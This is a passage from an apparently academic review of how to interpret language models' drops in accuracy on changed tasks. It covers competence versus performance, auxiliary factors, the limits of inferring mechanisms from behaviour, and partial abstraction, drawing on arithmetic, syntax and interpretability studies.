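The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The trend was statistically significant for word prediction (p = 0.005), analogies with digits (p = 0.009) and, less clearly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for problems like the one about the coat. The Pythia models mostly didn't show it. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, on digit analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. On both tasks, the less demanding method detected the ability earlier.

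Guessing could also explain the reasoning results. A model that can't do the task will sometimes pick the right answer from a list by chance, but will hardly ever write it by chance. Weak models could therefore show a large gap without having any hidden ability, and the gap would still shrink as models learned the task. This explanation doesn't apply to the grammar test, where guessing gives 50% with either method, or to word prediction, which involves no guessing. But the grammar result was the weakest of the three significant ones, and some of the models were hardly better than chance when asked for a judgment.

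### Whether the distinction applies to machines

In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir (2023) rejects the idea that a language model can have knowledge that its performance doesn't show. People can often correct a grammatical slip if they have more time. Katzir thinks extra time does not help models, so "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy think his reasoning is that a model with fixed parameters always computes the same probabilities for the same text.

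This last point is true, but it doesn't rule out a gap between competence and performance. A calculator with a broken display is just as predictable. It shows the same wrong digits every time, even though its arithmetic circuit works. Whether a system can have such a gap depends on whether it has separate parts, so that one can work while another fails.

The claim about extra time was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. A model doesn't benefit from waiting, but it can benefit a lot from writing more before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a model solved more hard maths and science problems when it could write more. The small model tested on base-7 addition also clearly had some ability that its first answers didn't show, since it usually failed on the first attempt but solved nearly all the problems within 32 attempts.

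Katzir's objection does point to a real difference between models and people. People's tiredness and distraction come and go, but a wording that makes a model fail once will usually make it fail again. Auxiliary factors in models can therefore cause errors as systematic as those caused by a missing abstraction, so we can't tell from systematic errors alone which is responsible.

Hu and Levy propose that a model's competence is the information in its probabilities for sentences, and its performance is how it responds to prompts. This distinction is clear, but it may separate the two in the wrong place. In the best-known case where adding examples to a prompt revealed a competence the model had seemed to lack, researchers had already been using the model's probabilities when they found the failure.

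### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the inner verb "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on sentences like this by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. Without the words "near the cabinet", the models almost always preferred the right form of the inner verb. With a three-word phrase like this, they did worse than chance when the inner subject was singular and the nouns around it were plural ("The keys that the man near the cabinets holds"). In an earlier experiment in Italian, people also found the inner verb hard but stayed above chance.

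Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers have a weakness in processing recursive structure. But their comparison of the models with people was uneven. Millière points out that the people had received instructions, examples, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences.

Lappin reports that Lampinen (2024) gave models some help too, by putting example sentences in the prompts of two versions of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. The larger one beat people on almost every structure. The two examples contained less information than the instructions people had received. Both models improved significantly with eight examples.

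This result shows that the human advantage doesn't hold for all transformers. It doesn't show that GPT-2 had the competence, because Chinchilla is larger and newer. The improvement from two examples to eight is clearer evidence that the prompt matters, because the models stayed the same.

Examples can also teach, however. Two examples are unlikely to teach nested clauses to a model that doesn't understand them at all, but they might reveal a trick that works on the test. In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, Hardt (2025) looked for such tricks, using sentences with up to four clauses nested inside the main one. For example, "The teacher the student the driver the girl saw hit likes is happy" has three. The models had to say who saw whom (the girl saw the driver). The table shows how often they were right with no examples and with five.

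| Model | One nested clause, no examples (%) | One nested clause, five examples (%) | Four nested clauses, no examples (%) | Four nested clauses, five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 | 100 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5 | 76 | 45.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Llama 3 70B would seem to understand the hardest sentences better than GPT-4 when neither is given examples, but the order is reversed with five examples. The smallest model failed almost every time even on "The teacher the student saw is happy". Hardt counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly, so this model may have answered in the wrong form.

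GPT-4's improvement might come from a trick. The two nouns just before "saw" are always the right ones, in reverse order, so a model could find them without understanding the sentence. To make the trick harder to use, Hardt asked about the next verb instead ("Who hit who?"). On the sentences with four nested clauses, GPT-4 got 0% right with no examples, 41% with five and 84% with 25. When some of the noun phrases were also longer than others, so that counting words no longer worked, it got 26% with five examples and 63.5% with 15. It still improved a lot but needed more examples, as we would expect if it was learning something from them beyond what the task was. Hardt thinks it would be premature to credit GPT-4 with pure competence.

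Lappin also cites a 2025 argument by Oh and Linzen that current models generally do better than people on most linguistic tasks because the models have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text, while human memory is more limited. If they are right, the performance limit that Chomsky described in people now matters less for models than for people.

### What it means for a model to try

If someone doesn't answer a question because they didn't hear it, we don't count it as a wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* uses a similar idea to argue that, roughly, a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". Philosophers have long analysed human abilities in this way, but it isn't obvious what trying means for a language model.

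Harding and Sharadin say that a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at that task. With this definition, they avoid assuming that a model has intentions. In the behavioural test they offer, the output should change when someone changes a feature that matters to the task, and stay the same when they change one that doesn't.

For example, suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "+" becomes "plus". Now suppose the prompt was "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The answer is still correct, but it wouldn't change with the numbers, so the model was trying to follow the instruction, not to add.

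Their full definition says that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across questions if it tries. Background conditions include the prompt and the way the program picks words from the model's probabilities. To apply the definition, researchers run the questions under several sets of conditions, throw out the answers that weren't attempts, and see how often the rest are right. This rules out conditions that make the task trivial, such as a prompt that contains the answer, because a model that repeats that answer is copying it rather than attempting the task.

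This changes what a drop means. Leaving aside lucky successes, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model tries, multiplied by its success rate when it does:

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try)

A score of 40% could come from a model that tries on 42% of the questions and gets 95% of those right, or from one that tries on every question and gets 40% right. The first model probably has the capability, and the second doesn't, at least under those conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that examples in the prompt mainly make a model more likely to try, while step-by-step prompting makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

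We can apply their test to 27 + 62 in base 9. Suppose a model answers 89, and still answers 89 when the prompt specifies base 8. Its answer doesn't change with the base, so it wasn't trying to add in base 9, and the mistake is little evidence of whether it could. Suppose another model answers 80 in base 9 and 101 in base 8. Both answers are wrong, but they are what we would get by using the right base and dropping the first carry. This model was trying to add in the base it was given, so its mistakes do count as evidence against its capability.

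That verdict may seem to give the first model too much credit. The model may never respond to the base because it has no representation of the base, in which case researchers would discard all its answers and have none left to judge. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about crediting a model with a capability when it tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also consider an amendment requiring that the model have some likely course of action that would lead to success. If no prompt gets a model to use the base, the model would fail that requirement.

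The test also has a surprising result for changes to a question that leave its answer the same. If a model answers "57" to one wording and "58" to another, its output depends on something irrelevant. Under a strict reading of the test, even the correct "57" then doesn't count as an attempt to add. So a drop in accuracy caused by rewording can cast doubt on the model's earlier successes as well as reveal new failures. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test is coarse and that behaviour can't always show what best explains an output, so researchers may have to look inside the model.

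The definition favours testing each model under the conditions that suit it best. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) argue in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that experiments designed to create the most favourable circumstances have led researchers who study how people understand other minds to neglect performance. People who use language models also care how they perform under ordinary conditions. A capability that appears only with 25 carefully chosen examples may be real, but it won't help someone who types a single question.

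### How to test an appeal to an auxiliary factor

The list of conditions in the brackets has no limit, so a defender of a model's competence can always blame a failure on another unmet condition. If defenders can excuse every failure this way, no failure can show that the model lacks the competence.

Research on children shows both how this can happen and how to avoid it. Children under four usually fail the false-belief task, in which they have to recognise that someone believes something untrue. Some psychologists thought that these children already had the necessary concepts, and blamed the task's demands on attention and self-control. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, pointed out that this couldn't explain why social and linguistic factors also affect when children pass. Westra still held that young children have the competence, and proposed that they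 fail because they misinterpret what they are being asked. A critic could see this as one excuse replacing another, but it does at least make a new prediction, that children's experience of conversations about beliefs will affect when they pass.

Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) tested an explanation of this kind directly. Some children who pass the false-belief task fail when the belief is true, which looks like a gap in their understanding. When the researchers removed features of the task that might have misled the children about the question's meaning, the failures disappeared.

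An appeal to an auxiliary factor is testable if its defenders name the factor and predict that removing it will restore accuracy on problems that still need the abstraction. They should also have some reason, other than the failure itself, to think that the factor is separate from the competence. If accuracy doesn't recover, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, and they should say so before they propose another.

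Wu and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 by about 15 points, but left it far below its score in base 10. Having no room to write out its working may explain part of GPT-4's poor performance in base 9, but something else must explain the rest.

Sixteen worked examples did much more, but they could have helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give, by making it clear that the base mattered, or by giving it information about how to add in base 9. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the model base-10 examples with the same layout. If those helped as much, the layout was probably the problem. If only base-9 examples helped, the model either needed a stronger cue or learned the method from them. Giving the base-9 examples to a model known to lack the abstraction would show how much a model can learn from them. If that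 model improved as much, GPT-4's improvement would be poor evidence that it already had the abstraction.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a small amount of further training produces a capability, the model probably had it already, and that the computing power required could measure how hard the capability is to bring out. By that standard, success after two example sentences is better evidence of a hidden competence than success after thousands of training problems.

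Failed attempts to restore accuracy are also informative. Each time researchers remove a plausible obstacle and accuracy doesn't recover, the failure becomes harder to explain if the model has the competence. By Bayes' rule, this makes it more likely that the competence is absent. Nim's failure to learn sign language was informative for the same reason.

Mechanistic interference is the hardest factor to test in this way, because no change to the prompt is guaranteed to switch off the competing mechanism. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers should then look inside the model for the mechanism that would have given the right answer. They warn that researchers can find such a mechanism even when it contributes little to the network's behavior, so researchers would also have to show that it produces right answers when nothing interferes.

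## The view that behaviour cannot identify the mechanism behind it

The first two views disagree about what causes a drop, but both rely mainly on models' answers to explain it. According to a third view, answers can't identify the cause, because many different mechanisms give the same answers. A score only narrows the possibilities to a class of mechanisms. A model that scores 95% on base-9 sums might add column by column in base 9, translate into base 10 and back, or add as if the numbers were in base 10 and then correct the result. Low scores don't identify the mechanism either. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had similar drops but different internal signatures, and a single drop can fit five different explanations.

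An accuracy score is still evidence about the mechanism, because it counts against any mechanism that would have made that score unlikely. The dispute is about how many mechanisms remain plausible, and whether the differences between them matter.

### Machines that no test can tell apart

Moore (1956) gave an early mathematical version of this view in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. He imagined an experimenter who can feed symbols into a machine with a finite number of internal states and read its output, but can't open it. He called two states indistinguishable if every possible sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both.

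Suppose a box has a button and a light, and the light is on whenever someone has pressed the button an odd number of times. The box might switch between two states, or it might count 0, 1, 2, 3 and start again, with the light on at 1 and 3. In the second box, the light behaves the same way from state 0 as from state 2, however many presses follow, so nobody could find out which box they had by pressing the button.

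Real experiments are also finite, and Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in another experiment. For example, a third box might match the first two for a thousand presses and then jam. If we know in advance how many states the machine could have, then under certain conditions a long enough experiment can identify it, apart from differences like the one between the first two boxes.

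*The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) applied a similar argument to psychology. Psychologists disagreed about whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as abstract descriptions, called propositions. Anderson thought that behaviour couldn't settle this, because a theory of representation predicts nothing without a theory of the processes that use the representation. Different representations can produce the same behaviour if the processes that use them differ in a way that compensates.

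The proof is short. Let E be the process that encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T the process that transforms the representation, and D the process that turns the result into a response R. Then

R = D(T(E(S)))

Now take a rival theory whose representations correspond one-to-one to those of the first theory. Let f convert a representation in the first theory into its counterpart in the rival, and let f⁻¹ convert it back. The rival's processes can be

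- E* = f·E, which encodes the stimulus and converts the result
- T* = f·T·f⁻¹, which converts back, applies the old transformation and converts again
- D* = D·f⁻¹, which converts back and responds

When these run in order, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so the response is the same. For example, if the first mechanism adds strings of base-9 digits column by column, and f translates base 9 into base 10, then T* is ordinary base-10 addition, D* translates the answer back, and both mechanisms give the same answer to every sum.

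Anderson also discussed an experiment in which Cooper and Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each one was normal or a mirror image. One theory is that people rotate a mental picture in small steps until it is upright. Anderson's alternative is that they store a list of lines and angles and change one number, the letter's orientation, in equally small steps. Both theories can predict the same answers and response times, provided each step takes the same amount of time.

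The proof requires the rival representation to preserve every distinction that the original makes. For example, a representation that lost the base could not imitate one that kept it. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported Anderson's conclusions. The paper lists five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function like f relates the states of rival theories. The proof does not apply where no such function exists, so the argument covers only rivals that preserve the same distinctions, but there are many of those, as the base-9 example shows.

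Anderson still saw value in psychological theories. If a theory that combines a representation with a process makes a false prediction, that theory and every theory equivalent to it are false. Anderson also thought that decisive physiological data could settle the question but were unlikely to be found, whereas the equivalent data for language models are available.

### Arriving with and without a map

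Yetman illustrates the same problem without mathematics, using maps of Toronto. In one example, a person gets lost by holding an accurate map the wrong way round. In another, a map shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, but a driver who stays on the highways will do just as well with it as with an accurate map.

People can also arrive without a map, for example by memorising a list of turns. The computing equivalent is a look-up table, like the store of base-10 sums. Yetman points out that a table can reproduce any finite function that a system with representations can compute. People without a map often get lost too, so neither arriving nor getting lost shows whether someone has a map.

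A closed road would be a harder test, much as a changed rule is for a language model. The driver with a list of turns would probably get lost, but so would the driver with the highway map if the detour went through side streets. If both fail, we can't tell which driver has no map and which has a partly wrong one. If a driver succeeds on many unexpected detours, a short list of turns is a very poor explanation, although a long enough list could still cover them all.

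### What a changed answer proves

Some conclusions do follow from behaviour, and one of them applies directly to answer-preserving changes. Write v for the features of a problem that determine its right answer. For 27 + 62, these are the two numbers, the operation and the base. Suppose that a model's answer y depends only on v:

y = g(v)

If someone rewords the question, the prompt changes from x to x′ but v stays the same. Since v(x′) = v(x), it follows that g(v(x′)) = g(v(x)), so the answer can't change. If it does change, the assumption was false, and something else, s, must also affect the output:

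y = g(v, s)

However, v is still in the formula. Suppose a model adds correctly when the question contains a plus sign but gives an answer that is one too high when the question is in words. It answers 89 to "27 + 62" and 90 to "What do 27 and 62 come to?" The wording affects the answer, but the model is still using the numbers. If 27 becomes 28 in the worded question, it answers 91. A changed answer proves that the model's output doesn't depend on v alone, but the output may still depend partly on v.

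This argument only works for changes that do not affect v, such as new wording or irrelevant names. New numbers in a word problem change v but not the method. If a model never carried, its answers would depend only on the numbers and the operation, but its accuracy would still fall if the new numbers required more carries.

There is also the problem of sampling noise. Most programs pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model can give two answers to exactly the same prompt. The argument then applies to the probabilities of the answers:

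P(y | x′) = P(y | x) whenever v(x′) = v(x)

If a model's answers vary by chance, one changed answer does not show that the wording matters. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the wording. If researchers ask every question once in each of two wordings, the model will get one version right and the other wrong on an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions, even though the wording has no effect. To show that the wording matters, they need a difference in accuracy that is too large to be explained by chance.

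Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, handles the randomness by treating the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, as part of the input. Runs with different seeds then count as different inputs, and the same input always gets the same answer. Researchers can also have the program always choose the most probable token, which needs no seed. A changed answer then proves that the wording had some influence, but that influence may be tiny. If 89 has a probability of 50.1% and 90 has 49.9%, a slight shift caused by the wording can change the answer from 89 to 90.

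Failure on a counterfactual task locates the problem even less precisely. Changing the base changes v, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that anything irrelevant affected it. A model that answers 89 in both bases could have any of several failures described earlier, from having no representation of the base to a memorised answer overriding a correct one.

### What different answers require

Some wrong answers are better evidence of an internal distinction than others. Suppose a model answers 89 to a problem in base 10 and 80 to the same problem in base 9. The second answer is wrong, but it differs from the first, which requires a difference inside the model.

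Mahran states the principle in general terms. Call two inputs equivalent for a system, written s₁ ≡ s₂, if they put it in the same internal state. If the system's answer β depends on the input only through that state, then

s₁ ≡ s₂ implies β(s₁) = β(s₂)

If a model gives different answers to two inputs, its internal states must differ too. If no answer is right for both inputs, a model that can't distinguish them must get at least one wrong. A model that answers 89 when asked to work in base 10 and 100 when asked to work in base 9 is right both times, so its internal states must distinguish the two prompts.

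A model must distinguish two prompts with different correct answers to get both right, but distinguishing them isn't sufficient. If it answers 89 to both, it may still distinguish them internally and fail to use the difference.

A transformer always starts with different activations for "base 9" and "base 10" because the tokens are different. As Mahran notes, any system that can copy its input can tell all its inputs apart, and that doesn't make it competent at anything else. Different answers, with the random choices held fixed, show that the initial difference persisted to the activations from which the model computes its answer. But the model might still be reacting to the word "nine" without representing nine as the number at which to carry. To show that it represents nine this way, researchers would need to test whether its answers change in the right way across many bases and sums.

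### The same accuracy from different computations

The arguments so far show that different mechanisms could produce the same scores. Networks trained on the same task do sometimes learn different mechanisms. The clearest example is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 10 is 6 because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this kind of addition, with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks learned to place the numbers around circles but used the circles in at least two ways.

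Networks that used the "clock" algorithm added the two numbers' angles, like moving a clock hand forward. Networks that used the "pizza" algorithm took the midpoint between the two numbers and identified the sum from the line on which it fell. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. Both midpoints are on the line between 3 and 9, and both pairs add up to 6 on the clock.

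The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is then at the centre, which is on every line. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair on opposite sides of one circle was closer together on another.

Both kinds of network could add perfectly, so accuracy couldn't distinguish them. But a network using the pizza algorithm was less confident on a given circle when the two numbers were far apart, whereas this distance made no difference to the clock algorithm. The scores the networks gave to the possible answers were therefore evidence of which algorithm they used. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting parameters could determine which algorithm it learned, and that some networks ran several in parallel.

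He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general way to work out whether an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism. They compare the actual mechanism, θ, with every mechanism θ′ that would make the claim false. The information distance is

D* = max_w min_θ′ Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here *a* is a type of trial, such as a base-9 sum, and wₐ is the share of trials of that type. Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of the possible results if θ is the mechanism. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence a trial provides on average for θ over a rival mechanism θ′. The formula finds the rival that is hardest to tell apart from θ and the mix of trials that best distinguishes the two.

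If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If D* is positive, an experimenter who accepts an error probability of α needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average.

To see what this means for a test of addition, suppose a model adds directly in base 9 and is right 90% of the time. A rival mechanism that uses stored base-10 sums is right 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76, so at α = 0.05 it could take as few as two sums to rule out this rival. Now add a rival that translates into base 10 and is right 85% of the time. The divergence falls to about 0.011, and the minimum rises to about 275 sums. If the translator is also right 90% of the time, the divergence is zero, and no number of scores can show that the model adds directly in base 9. (Recording which wrong answers the model gives might still help, if the two mechanisms make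 different mistakes.)

He and his colleagues built an exact case of this kind with two small networks, one whose units feed back into one another and one that passes signals along a chain. Two steps after any given input, both networks have the same output probabilities, so tests of input and output at that point cannot tell them apart (D* is zero). By also recording one internal unit, the researchers could expect to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. With all four units, they could expect to reach those odds after about four trials.

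They also trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running internal state. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which units held the odd-or-even information, the researchers used activation patching to identify the smallest set of units whose copied values produced the expected output more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

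The same method gave different results for language models that were almost equally accurate. In a study by He and colleagues, six versions of GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". All six were right at least 98.9% of the time. At the 90% threshold, OpenAI's original model needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while the other five versions, which differed from one another only in random seed, needed two each. At a 95% threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

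The evidence from the language models is weaker than the evidence from modular addition, where the clock and pizza networks combine the numbers in different ways. The method used on the language models measures the size of the set that carries the information, and two networks could run the same algorithm with sets of different sizes. The result also depends on the threshold, since the five models that differed by seed all looked alike at 90%.

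He and his colleagues are not sceptical of evidence from inside models. They tested 223 claims of the form "at most this many heads are enough" on seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and established 220 of them. Each took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions.

### When looking inside leaves several explanations

Examining a network's internals can still leave more than one explanation of its behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose XOR, a task simple enough to check almost exhaustively. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Researchers can test this behaviour completely because there are only four possible pairs of inputs, but there are many ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether either the first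 input is 1 and the second is 0, or the second is 1 and the first is 0. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas, even with a limit on their depth.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR perfectly, then looked for explanations in two ways. They first searched for circuits, parts of a network that can do the task alone, and found 85 that worked perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way of reading its units as logical operations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

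The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting with two of the formulas and looking for places in the network where the activations behaved like a formula's intermediate steps, even when the researchers altered those activations. They found perfect matches for both formulas, 159 in total. By the usual standards of interpretability research, the network was running two different algorithms in many different places.

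Zhong and colleagues found different networks with the same behaviour, whereas Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible accounts of one network. Some of the 45,000 accounts may pass the tests only because the standards are too loose. But a researcher who stops looking after finding one algorithm that passes can't assume it is the only one.

### One mechanism at a coarser level

One can reply that many circuits may be versions of one mechanism, just as two engines can have different bolts and still work in the same way. On this reply, we care about the mechanism, rather than the particular circuit, when we ask whether a model has an abstraction.

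In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. A model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and used different connections, which could easily look like a separate mechanism for rare tokens.

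But the circuits were largely interchangeable. Connections found only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Circuits also differed when the researchers repeated the extraction on tokens of the same frequency, so much of the variation came from the search method.

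A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer when given another. In six models that used separate components for these two rules, the same tests detected the difference. The researchers could still have missed very small differences in the main experiment, or differences inside individual components.

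This is a good reply to the XOR result, because it suggests that many of the circuits researchers find in one model are interchangeable. It doesn't show that two different models with the same behaviour always share a mechanism, even at a coarser level.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work in the same way without needing to know what the mechanism is. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. If they can't tell the difference, the two models probably work in the same way, and the score is close to 1.

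They first tried this on a task with known solutions: checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, but the method could tell the six solutions apart. The scores also reflected which solutions were related, averaging 0.43 among the four sorting solutions and 0.01 between the sorting and counting solutions.

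On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Pythia models of different sizes mostly matched one another, and so did GPT-2 models. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, but the average between them was only 0.13. So the coarser level removes only some of the differences.

How precisely we need to identify the mechanism depends on the question. If we want to know whether a model can add in any base, it may not matter whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, since both depend only on the numbers. The difference would matter if some change broke one algorithm but not the other.

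### Whether simplicity and training history narrow the class

Two mechanisms that give exactly the same answers may not be equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, testing those answers doesn't change the mechanisms' relative odds. Those odds have to be based on other considerations, such as what fits inside the model, how the model was likely to learn the task, and which explanation is simpler.

There are about 10²⁰⁰ ordered pairs of 100-digit numbers, so no model could store all their sums. Knowing the training data can also help rule out memorization. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello but left out a quarter of the possible game positions and moves. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal. It couldn't have looked up the omitted positions in a table of games it had seen. Researchers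 can't usually make this argument about a commercial model, because they don't know exactly what was in its training data.

Simplicity is a less reliable guide. A model that already adds well in base 10 might only need to learn to convert between bases, even though a general addition procedure looks simpler. Anderson found a similar difficulty with mental images, since a single code for pictures and words would simplify the theory, but the mind would be more efficient with separate codes for different kinds of information. Méloux and colleagues also could not narrow the explanations of their networks to one by choosing the simplest.

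Training history is also limited evidence about a model's mechanism. The five GPT-2 models in He and colleagues' study had the same training recipe, but at the stricter threshold they didn't all need the same number of heads. In one language model, the number changed from two to three and back during the second half of training.

It is also unclear whether the XOR problem gets better or worse in large language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logical functions, the number of explanations for each function fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks, so they may leave less room for rival explanations. But widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits,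 and language models are far larger.

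## The view that partial robustness reflects partial abstraction

Models often do worse on a changed task without failing it completely. GPT-4 scored 38.6% in base-9 addition, for example, which is far better than guessing. Researchers who hold the fourth view think a model with a score like this has an abstraction that only works for some cases, is too weak to determine every answer, or operates alongside memorised answers. They therefore think it's a mistake to ask whether the model has the abstraction or lacks it.

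Partial abstraction is a natural explanation for an intermediate score, but "partial" can mean several things. A model whose abstraction is complete can get the same score.

### Graded knowledge in infants

Psychologists developed the idea of partial knowledge to explain a mismatch in how infants respond to hidden objects. From about three and a half months, infants look longer at impossible events involving hidden objects, which suggests that they expect a hidden object to still be there. Yet they don't retrieve hidden objects until about eight months. Many psychologists explained this delay the way the second view explains models' failures. They thought that younger infants already had the principle that hidden objects continue to exist, but couldn't yet perform one action in order to perform another, such as pulling away a cloth to grab a toy.

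Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, tested this explanation by teaching 7-month-olds the missing skill, which was pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. They then put either a transparent or an opaque screen in front of the toy. If the infants had only lacked the skill, the type of screen shouldn't have mattered. With the transparent screen, the infants pulled in the towel on 73% of trials when there was a toy on it and 33% when there wasn't. With the opaque screen, the figures were 46% and 36%, so a toy they had just seen disappear made little difference. Two further experiments, in which infants pushed a button instead, had similar results and made some other explanations less likely, such as that the infants thought the toy couldn't pass through the opaque screen.

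Each experiment had only 12 infants, and almost as many again dropped out, mostly because they didn't learn the skill. Munakata and colleagues also accept that some other deficit, such as in memory or attention, could explain the results. But they prefer the explanation that an infant's representation of a hidden object gets stronger gradually, with experience. A weak representation may be enough to make an infant look longer at something odd, but not enough to make them reach. This would also explain why 5-month-olds reach for objects in the dark, where they can't see a screen that conflicts with their weak representation of the hidden object.

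*Connectionist models of development* (Munakata and McClelland, 2003) describes several ways a representation in a neural network can be weak. It can involve fewer units, activate them less, or contain more noise. It can also be too weak to override a habit. For example, 3-year-olds who have been sorting cards by colour tend to continue even after adults repeatedly tell them to sort by shape. In network models of this behaviour, the habit is stored in the connections between units, while the new rule exists only as temporary activity, so the network keeps following the habit when that activity is weak.

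A language model that keeps giving base-10 answers after being told to use base 9 might be failing for a similar reason. For instance, the attention heads that would apply the new rule may be only weakly active. However, the similar behaviour isn't enough to show that the cause is similar.

### Five ways to fall from 90% to 60%

Suppose a model solves 90% of the standard problems and 60% of the changed ones, and guessing almost never works. At least five explanations are consistent with these scores.

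1. The model's procedure covers only some kinds of problem. For example, it might always get sums with at most one carry right and always get the others wrong. If 90% of the standard problems and 60% of the changed ones have at most one carry, it will get exactly these scores.
2. The model has memorised the answers to 75% of the standard problems, and it solves the rest with a procedure that is right 60% of the time. Its standard score is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. It hasn't memorised any of the changed problems, so it scores 0.6 on those.
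3. The model has a fully general procedure and gets each step right 95% of the time. The standard problems take two steps and the changed ones take ten. Its scores are 0.95², or about 0.90, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.
4. The model has a general procedure that always runs and always finds the right answer, but a memorised wrong answer sometimes overrides it. This happens on 10% of the standard problems and 40% of the changed ones.
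5. The model can solve every problem, but not on every attempt. Each attempt has a 90% chance of success on any standard problem and a 60% chance on any changed one.

A procedure with limited coverage is the clearest case of a partial abstraction, but how abstract it is depends on what limits it. An addition procedure that handles up to one carry, however the question is worded, is a complete abstraction of a smaller task, because the number of carries is a feature of the sum. If the procedure worked only for pairs of numbers that often appear together in text, it would be much less of an abstraction, because its limit would depend on a surface feature.

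When the model answers most of the standard problems from memory, the procedure does equally well on both versions. The whole drop in accuracy comes from losing the memorised answers, so its size is evidence about memorisation, not abstraction. The 60% score is a better guide to the procedure, but it doesn't show why the procedure fails on the other 40%.

A model that occasionally slips in a long calculation has a complete abstraction, just as a person who makes a mistake adding a long column of figures still knows how to add. A model whose answers are overridden by a habit also has a complete abstraction, although the abstraction only partly controls what the model writes. Millière and Rathkopf would credit this second model with full competence. But research on children suggests that a strong procedure that gets overridden can't always be clearly distinguished from a weak one. Whether a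 habit overrides a new rule depends on the strength of both, so the same failure can be described as a habit that is too strong or a rule that is too weak.

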